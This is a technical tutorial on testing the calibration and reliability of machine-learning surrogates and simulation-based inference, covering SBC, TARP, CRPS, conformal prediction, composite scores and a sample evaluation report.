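In the two-density example, let the reference point be (10, 10) and the true pair (3, 7). The distance between them is 7.6, and about 46% of the separately drawn pairs are closer to the reference point, so f is 0.46. For any true pair that adds up to 10, f lies between 0.39 and 0.79. Because f should be below 0.39 in 39% of cases but never is, the test detects the fault.

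TARP needs only samples, so it also works for images. Lemos and colleagues used it on reconstructions of distant galaxies with 256 unknowns. With 500 simulations, an exact method passed and a slightly biased one failed.

### A method that ignores the data can pass

Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an instrument reads it to within 1. A method that ignores the reading and always returns the prior will still have flat rank histograms, because the true values and the samples both come from the prior. Its 80% interval, 10 to 90, contains 80% of the true values, but a method that used the reading could achieve the same coverage with an interval 1.6 wide. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, warn that a method that always returns the prior would pass any joint calibration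 test perfectly, and conclude that calibration tests are necessary but not sufficient.

Lemos and colleagues, on the other hand, describe TARP as necessary and sufficient, but under different conditions. Their proof requires correct coverage at every level and under every rule for placing the reference points, including rules that use the data. It also assumes continuous distributions and exact coverage, which no finite number of simulations can establish.

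They showed why the rule matters by testing a method that returned a prior about 70 times as wide as the true posterior. The method passed when they placed the reference points at random, without looking at the data, and failed when they placed them near the first measurement. In the 0-to-100 example, the tester can put the reference point at the reading. The truth is then at most 1 away, but at most about 2% of the samples are that close, so f is always tiny.

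Published tests don't always meet this condition. *Exploring the BSM parameter space with Neural Network aided Simulation-Based Inference* (Chatterjee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls TARP necessary and sufficient but draws its reference points uniformly, regardless of the data. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) treats a matching TARP curve as the sign of a trustworthy posterior, and *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) repeats the claim that a match at every level identifies the true posterior. Anyone relying on a TARP result should first check how the researchers placed the reference points.

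SBC has a similar remedy. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the unknown. They recommend the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if a given value were true. A reading of 73 is quite probable if the true value is 73.4 and impossible if it is 12, so if a method returned samples from the prior, the truth would almost always rank above them. They show that such quantities can in principle detect any error in the posterior. The warning from Dax and colleagues therefore applies only to tests that compare values without using the data.

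Dax and colleagues also describe a test that needs neither reference points nor a likelihood. The tester trains a classifier to distinguish true values from the method's samples, giving it the corresponding data each time. If the classifier is right clearly more than half the time on new cases, the posterior is wrong. A method that returns the prior fails easily, because a value of 12 paired with a reading of 73 is obviously a sample.

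### Passing both tests while wasting data

SBC and TARP average over all the true values in the prior, but the real universe has only one true value. *Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier, 2026) tested whether networks that pass both are reliable at a single value. The unknown parameter, f_NL, measures how far the density variations in the early universe departed from a normal distribution. They trained networks on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300. They chose one set of networks by its SBC and TARP results, so the fact that these networks passed is weak evidence that they are reliable.

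They then ran the networks on 1,000 simulations in which f_NL was always 0, and compared them with a conventional calculation that assumes normally distributed measurements. The data were the power spectrum of the density and the bispectrum, which measures how waves of three lengths are linked.

| Data | Network, 68% intervals | Network, 95% intervals | Conventional, 68% intervals | Conventional, 95% intervals |
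|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 58% | 93% | 71% | 97% |
| Bispectrum | 60% | 95% | 72% | 99% |
| Both | 62% | 96% | 71% | 97% |

The standard error for the 68% intervals is about 1.5 points, so the networks' shortfall isn't due to chance. But even an exact posterior can have the wrong coverage at one true value. For example, if the data contain no information, the exact posterior is the prior. In the 0-to-100 example, its 80% interval then always covers a true value of 50 and never covers 5. Alokda and colleagues therefore use these figures to compare the two methods, not to pass or fail either one.

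The networks failed most clearly when combining the two kinds of data. Using both should usually give a narrower posterior than using either alone. The conventional calculation produced a combined posterior at least as narrow as the narrower single-data posterior in 84.3% of the simulations. The networks did so in only 6.7%, or 19.8% for a version chosen by its training error instead of by calibration tests.

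The 68% intervals of the combined posteriors covered the truth 62% of the time. Alokda and colleagues call these posteriors underconfident, but if they were merely too wide, their intervals would have covered the truth more than 68% of the time. Their centres must also have been further from the truth, as one would expect if the network failed to use part of the data. A method can be perfectly calibrated while using only part of the data, or even none, as when it returns the prior.

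The study covers one unknown, one true value and one type of network. The conventional calculation is an imperfect standard, because only the power spectrum passed all six tests for normality. Alokda and colleagues call for future work on tests at fixed true values, tests more sensitive to the tails of the posterior, and goodness-of-fit tests that don't need a likelihood. Their comparison of separate and combined data is already a useful test that doesn't require a conventional method.

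### When two tests disagree

In *VROOM-SBI*, Pal and Jagannathan (2026) trained 20 networks to infer how magnetic fields in space rotate polarised radio waves. Most of the unknowns failed SBC, but 15 of the 20 networks passed TARP and the rest showed only small deviations. They relied on TARP, arguing that correlations between unknowns and their rule of sorting the sources of rotation by size can both skew SBC's ranks even if the posterior is right.

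This conflicts with Talts and colleagues' theorem that an exact posterior gives flat ranks for any single quantity, however strongly it is correlated with others. Sorting the true values and the samples in the same way doesn't change this. The SBC failures therefore point to an error in the posteriors or in the test setup.

Pal and Jagannathan also argue, correctly, that SBC can flag deviations too small to matter, but the deviations in their own coverage figures are large. In 200 test cases for each of the four simplest networks, the 68% intervals covered between 62% and 95% of the true values, depending on the unknown. For one of these networks, coverage was between 82% and 89% for all four unknowns, yet its TARP curve was off by less than 3 points on average.

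A small average deviation in TARP can hide a large error in the posterior's width. If a bell-shaped posterior is 1.4 times too wide and the reference point is far away, the 68% interval covers the truth about 84% of the time, but the TARP curve is off by only about 5 points on average. The largest deviation among the 20 networks was 5.5 points, so calling all the deviations small is too generous. When the two tests disagree, a tester should measure the coverage of each unknown separately and run both tests on a simple problem with a known posterior to find mistakes in the code.

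### Score an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same event, usually from slightly different starting conditions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole set with what happened. For members x₁ to x_M and an outcome y,

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the last average runs over all M² pairs, including each member with itself. Suppose three members forecast 8, 10 and 12 degrees and the outcome is 11. The average distance from the outcome is (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.67, and the average distance between members is 16/9 = 1.78, so the CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees. Lower is better. For a single forecast, the CRPS is just the absolute error, so a forecast of 10 would score 1.

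Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule that combines accuracy and calibration. Small ensembles score worse because they represent the distribution coarsely. To compare ensembles of different sizes, a tester can divide the sum over pairs of members by M(M − 1) instead of M², where M is the number of members.

The spread–error ratio tests calibration more directly. It is the ensemble's spread, meaning the square root of the average variance between members, divided by the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Suppose the average variance, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator for M members, is 4, and the ensemble mean is off by 1, −3, 3 and −1 degrees on four days. The spread is 2, the RMSE is √5 = 2.24, and the ratio is 0.89. The ideal ratio is √(M/(M + 1)), which is 0.87 for three members and nearly 1 for fifty. A ratio well below the ideal means that the ensemble is overconfident.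 Errors in the observations also lower the ratio, because they increase the measured RMSE.

As with expected calibration error (ECE), errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose a large ensemble has a spread of 2 every day, while its mean squared error is 1 on calm days and 7 on stormy ones. If calm and stormy days are equally common, the RMSE is 2 and the ratio is 1, but the spread is twice the typical error on calm days and too small on stormy ones. Testers should therefore compute the ratio separately for each kind of day. They can also make a rank histogram as in SBC, using the observed outcome as the truth.

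### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction adds error bars to any system, even one that gives a single number. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Collect n cases with known answers that the system didn't train on, and record the size of each error.
2. For 90% intervals, take the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1) from the smallest, rounding up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th.
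3. Use that error as the margin on every new prediction. If it is 1.4 degrees, a prediction of 20 becomes 18.6 to 21.4.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to theirs, so it has a 90% chance of being within the margin. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the system, but it is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the coverage from any one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

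The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. Suppose a system's intervals cover the truth in all of 80 easy cases and in 10 of 20 hard ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but coverage of the hard cases is only 50%. Using the same margin for every case tends to produce this pattern. Calibrating easy and hard cases separately helps if the user can tell them apart in advance. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% interval, and many more for a stable one.

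Conformal prediction can also produce sets of possible answers. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a language model the same question several times, ranks the distinct answers by frequency, and calibrates how many to keep. The "reliability level" is the number of calibration questions on which the most common answer is right, divided by one more than the total number of those questions. If it is right on 95 of 100 questions, the level is 95/101, or 94.1%. This is almost the same as accuracy, as Mouzouni acknowledges, so it can't show which individual answers to trust.

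A prediction set can't contain a right answer that the model never produces. Mouzouni reports coverage of at least 93% on the questions each model could solve, but a user with a new question doesn't know whether the model can solve it.

### Which test to use

| Output | Main test | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each case | Coverage at several levels | Width compared with a trivial baseline, and coverage in hard cases |
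| Samples of one unknown | SBC | Ranks of a quantity that uses the data |
| Samples of many unknowns, such as an image | TARP with reference points that depend on the data | Classifier test, and coverage of each important unknown |
| Ensemble forecast | CRPS compared with past weather for the same date | Spread–error ratio for each kind of day, and rank histogram |
| Single number | Conformal prediction | Coverage in hard cases |

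The smaller the error a test must detect, the more simulations it needs. An SBC histogram with 20 bars needs 400 simulations to average 20 per bar. Measuring 90% coverage to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 900 simulations, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,500. A test at a fixed true value needs a separate set of simulations for each value.

Tests on simulated data cannot show whether the simulator resembles reality. Dax and colleagues recommend posterior predictive checks for this. The tester draws samples from the posterior for a real observation, runs the simulator on each, and checks whether the real data look typical of the simulated data. A failure means the posterior or the simulator is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, since a method that returns the prior may well pass.

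The posterior also doesn't reliably widen when an input lies outside the training range. Pal and Jagannathan tested their networks on two such simulated signals. The first had a rotation of −900, in their units, while the training values ran from −500 to 500. The network predicted −212 with a standard deviation of 202, which is far wider than usual. In the second signal, another quantity was 400, while its training values went up to only 200. The network predicted 135.5 with a standard deviation of 37.2, which put the true value about seven standard deviations away. This second result contradicts their conclusion that the networks don't extrapolate with false confidence.

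Comparison with a slower, trusted method can reveal problems that the error bars don't show. On 100 points in a real image of a galaxy cluster, the same researchers' network gave rotations about 3 units lower than a conventional fit. The difference was smaller than the network's typical error bar of 3.8, so it would not have stood out at a single point. But it was mostly in the same direction, so averaging over many points would not remove it.

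If the simulator can't reproduce the real data, coverage measured on simulations is a poor guide to coverage on real cases. The best remedy is to correct the simulator and retrain the network. If researchers have enough real cases with known answers, they can also use conformal prediction on those, which gives error bars that don't depend on the simulator being right.

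## Put the measures together in one report

Testing one system with the measures described so far can produce a dozen or more numbers. Someone choosing between two systems would often prefer a single number for each, and several research groups have proposed ways to compute one.

### Two published composites

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* introduces a Physical Consistency Score for weather models. It averages four parts:

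- how closely the forecast wind follows the balanced wind
- how little the wind converges or spreads out, compared with how much it rotates
- how well the change of wind with height fits the temperature pattern
- how well the thickness of a layer of air fits its temperature.

Each part is max(0, 1 − R/R_max), where R is the size of the imbalance and R_max is a value chosen to represent severe imbalance. A score of 1 means perfect balance.

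ERA5 scores only about 0.55, because the real atmosphere is never fully balanced. The paper warns that a much higher score would indicate overly constrained dynamics, but it adds the score to a larger composite as if higher were always better. On day 5 of the forecast, the learned model FengWu had the highest score of the ten models tested, 0.667, but it would rank last if the models were ranked by how close they were to ERA5's 0.55.

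The larger composite combines physical consistency with five other parts, including effective resolution and the stability of the wind energy. FengWu's total rose from 0.382 on day 5 to 0.439 on day 15, although three of the six parts got worse and two stayed the same. The whole increase came from effective resolution, which rose from 0.050 to 1.000. That part penalises waves only for having too little energy, and by day 15 FengWu's waves had far too much. The paper points out this artefact but leaves it in the total.

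Singha (2025), in *Learning Under Laws*, proposes a Physics Violation Score for surrogates of fluid flow, where lower is better:

PVS = a × conservation residual + b × entropy violations + c × growth in roughness + d × bound violations.

Entropy violations are the share of grid cells that break a form of the second law of thermodynamics, and bound violations are impossible values such as negative densities. Singha doesn't give values for a, b, c and d or report any scores, so nobody else can compute comparable ones.

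The score also does not measure accuracy. Over 40 steps, the mean squared error of one of Singha's surrogates rose nearly 300-fold, while its error in total mass stayed below 10⁻⁹. For the equation Singha tested, a uniform field that never changes would get a perfect score of zero.

### How weights and scales reverse a ranking

Suppose surrogate A has an accuracy score of 0.9 and gains 0.5% of its energy per day, while surrogate B has an accuracy score of 0.7 and gains 0.2%. The formula 1 − drift/maximum turns this energy drift into a score. With a maximum of 1% per day, A gets 0.5 for drift and B gets 0.8.

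| How the two parts are combined | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, maximum drift 1% | 0.700 | 0.750 | B |
| 75% of the weight on accuracy, maximum drift 1% | 0.800 | 0.725 | A |
| Equal weights, maximum drift 10% | 0.925 | 0.840 | A |

The last row has the same weights as the first, but with a maximum of 10%, the drift scores become 0.95 and 0.98, so drift hardly affects the comparison. Something similar happens in the Physical Consistency Score, where layer thickness makes up a quarter of the weight but has almost no influence on the ranking because all ten models score about 0.9 on it.

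A tester can check how much the weights matter by trying several sets. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* did this for the larger composite, and the rankings from five sets agreed closely (0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). This is good evidence that moderate changes to those weights matter little, though putting all the weight on physical consistency would move FengWu from last place to first. The paper also cites the result to justify equal weights within the Physical Consistency Score, but the test didn't vary those weights.

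### Choosing without a single score

The alternative to a single score is a profile, which reports each measure separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recommends a profile for AI systems that do research, because a single score would hide important trade-offs. It also recommends stating explicit limits on where the system can be trusted. Kasteleyn and colleagues report nine separate measures for weather models.

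One reply is that users must still choose one system, so they will weigh the measures against each other anyway, and a composite at least makes the weights explicit. That is a fair point, but the right weights depend on the job, which the publisher of a composite usually doesn't know. Users can also narrow the choice without any weights:

1. Set a limit for each fault that would make the output unusable, and drop any system that exceeds one.
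2. Drop any system that does no better than some other system on every measure and worse on at least one.
3. Compare the remaining systems by the results of the decisions they lead to.

If a job can tolerate a drift of at most 0.3% per day, for example, only B is left.

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their measures in one average but treat safety as a separate hard constraint. If safety were part of the average, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

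They also leave accuracy out of their composite because they want to measure reliability separately from ability. Suppose an agent always solves the same one task in 100, takes the same steps every time, and states 1% confidence on every task. If rewording and tool failures don't change its results, the agent scores about 0.997 out of 1. A report that uses their composite therefore needs to give accuracy as well.

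### Score the decision

*Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) tested surrogates by the designs they would lead an engineer to choose. The task was to find the lightest 3D-printed lattice that could absorb the impact of a 6 kg weight dropped from half a metre, within limits on force and crushing distance. Each surrogate predicted how the force changes as a lattice crushes. A simple simulation then determined which of 25,000 candidate designs for each of five plastics really met the limits.

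Besides the error in the force curve, they measured:

- **Violation rate**, the share of the designs endorsed by the surrogate that the simulation rejects.
- **Precision-at-k**, the share of the surrogate's top k designs that meet the limits. Here the top designs are the lightest ones it endorses. If four of the top ten work, precision-at-10 is 0.4.
- **Regret**, the extra cost of the chosen design compared with the best one available. If the lightest working design in the top ten weighs 52 g and the lightest in the whole pool weighs 50 g, the regret is 2 g. If none of the ten works, it is infinite.

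The table compares a surrogate trained only on data with one whose training also penalised errors in the absorbed energy. Curve error is the RMSE divided by the range of forces.

| Plastic | Surrogate | Curve error | Violation rate | Precision-at-10 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-fibre nylon | Data only | 0.260 | 0.399 | 0.2 | 0.00 g |
| Carbon-fibre nylon | Energy penalty | 0.402 | 0 | 1.0 | 6.89 g |
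| PLA | Data only | 0.462 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.82 g |
| PLA | Energy penalty | 0.119 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.00 g |

For both plastics, the surrogate with the lower curve error had the lower precision. In carbon-fibre nylon, eight of the data-only surrogate's top ten designs would fail, and Cieślak and Czyżewski emphasise that curve error would miss this problem. But the data-only surrogate had the lower regret, because one of its two working designs was the lightest in the whole pool. It is therefore the better choice for an engineer who can test ten prototypes, while the other surrogate is better for one who can build only one.

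Some of these scores are worse than random choice would give. A quarter of the PLA designs met the limits, so ten random picks would have a precision of 0.25 on average, while the surrogate with the most accurate curves had a precision of 0.2. For the flexible plastic TPU, 65% of the designs met the limits, but all three surrogates tested had a precision of zero. Two of them also had a violation rate of zero. A surrogate that endorsed no designs would get the same violation rate, so the rate should be reported with the number of designs endorsed.

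Each row of the table comes from a single training run. The repeat runs didn't include the data-only surrogate, so it isn't clear how stable these reversals are. The simulation is also simplified, and nobody has calibrated it against real printed parts.

When a surrogate guides laboratory experiments, the number of measurements needed to reach the goal is a useful decision measure. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, replayed published experiments on tiny droplets and particles as if live. In 301 hard cases, a surrogate updated after every measurement took 5.72 measurements to come within 3% of the target size, compared with 11.35 for random choices.

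### Print the baselines beside the system

A tester should run several trivial baselines, such as random choice, through every measure and report their scores beside the system's. Each baseline in this table passes at least one measure without any skill.

| Trivial baseline | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen state: repeats the starting state | Conservation, spectrum, balance | Accuracy, except over short periods |
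| Blurred field | Conserved total, and often RMSE | Peak, spectrum, fluctuation energy |
| Smallest object that fits the readings | Data residual | Accuracy in the null space |
| Same answer in every run | Run-to-run consistency | Accuracy, agreement with the supplied table |
| Base rate stated for every answer | Expected calibration error | Discrimination |
| Prior returned whatever the data | Average coverage, SBC on the unknowns, TARP with random reference points | Interval width, tests that use the data |
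| Endorses no designs | Violation rate | Precision-at-k, regret |

If a baseline passes a measure, the measure can still be useful, but it should appear with one that the baseline fails.

A tester should also include a simple method that has some skill, such as a linear fit. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) measures how much of a neural network's improvement over a trivial predictor such a method achieves:

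share recovered = (simple − trivial) / (network − trivial),

where each term is a score on the same measure. If the RMSE is 5 for the trivial predictor, 3 for a linear fit and 2.5 for the network, the share is (3 − 5)/(2.5 − 5) = 0.8. The linear fit achieves 80% of the network's improvement.

### Better scores may not mean better reliability

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University raises the broader concern that a system can improve on every reliability measure without becoming more reliable in use. Its evidence comes from research it funded at Stanford. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images.

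The researchers measured five things: accuracy on familiar images, accuracy on slightly different ones, detection of very different ones, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly different images but didn't clearly improve calibration. CSET concludes that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve either.

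Those were image models from 2023 or earlier, but some scientific systems show the same pattern. Projection, for example, fixed the validity of predicted molecular structures but not their accuracy. The Princeton group that tested agent reliability found that calibration had improved in recent models but discrimination had in some cases got worse. But closing the water and energy budgets of a weather model also improved its rainfall forecasts.

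In Zhang, a surrogate model's good test scores didn't carry over to new data. The model, which predicts droplet size, had an average error of 5.3% on randomly held-out rows of its own data table but 11.0% on measurements from other publications. Its 90% intervals covered 91% of the held-out rows but only 55% of the outside measurements.

CSET notes that many training changes improved one measure without harming the others, so developers can fix known faults one at a time. Starting from a model already trained on a related task improved several measures at once, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images.

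The best answer is to test the system on cases from the setting where people will use it and score the resulting decisions. This measures performance in use, at least for cases like those tested. The concern still applies to conditions the test didn't include and to failures nobody thought to look for. CSET therefore advises against a single test procedure for reliability and recommends choosing measures for each use.

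### A sample report

**System and job.** This hypothetical surrogate uses readings from 16 thermometers to reconstruct the temperature across a hot metal plate and predict it for the next hour. Workers wrap the plate in insulation and wait for the hot spots to fade, and they can handle it once every point is below 50 °C. The surrogate approves a plate if the top of its 90% interval for the hottest point after an hour is below 50 °C.

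**Test data.** 500 plates simulated with a conventional solver, and 40 real plates photographed with a thermal camera.

The "Frozen" baseline repeats the surrogate's starting field. The "Uniform" baseline gives every point the average temperature of that field. The "Fixed range" baseline gives the same interval for every plate.

| Measure | Surrogate | Baselines | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE after an hour, simulated plates | 1.2 °C | Frozen 6.0 °C, uniform 2.5 °C | Solver |
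| RMSE after an hour, real plates | 2.1 °C | Frozen 6.3 °C, uniform 2.8 °C | Camera, accurate to about 0.5 °C |
| Change in the plate's average temperature over an hour, simulated plates | 0.4 °C on average, 1.5 °C at worst (1% and 4% of the 40 °C range in the test set) | Frozen 0, uniform 0 | Solver: 0.001 °C |
| Data residual at the 16 thermometers, in °C² | 4.3 | Frozen 4.3, uniform 1,160 | Noise alone: 16 × 0.5² = 4.0 |
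| Coverage of 90% intervals, simulated plates | 91%, average width 5 °C | Fixed range 90%, width 38 °C | 90% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, real plates | 70% (28 of 40), average width 5 °C | Fixed range 88%, width 38 °C | 90% |
| Real plates approved | 20, of which 2 were too hot | Uniform: 31, of which 6 were too hot. Approve none: 0 | 26 were cool enough |

**Assessment.** The surrogate fits the thermometer readings about as well as the noise allows. Its RMSE is about 50% lower than the uniform field's on simulated plates, but only about 25% lower on real ones. Its intervals are too narrow on real plates, and 2 of the 20 plates it approved would have been too hot to handle. The surrogate shouldn't approve plates on its own until someone has recalibrated its intervals on more real plates and tested them on others.

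**Known blind spots.**

- A hot spot smaller than the gap between thermometers may not affect any reading, so a small data residual can't rule one out.
- The same solver produced the training data and the simulated test plates, so the simulated results don't reveal its errors.
- Real plates lose some heat through the insulation, so the conservation check covers only simulated plates.
- All 40 real plates had the same thickness and were made of the same alloy.
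- The test stopped after an hour, and the drift in average temperature could keep growing after that.
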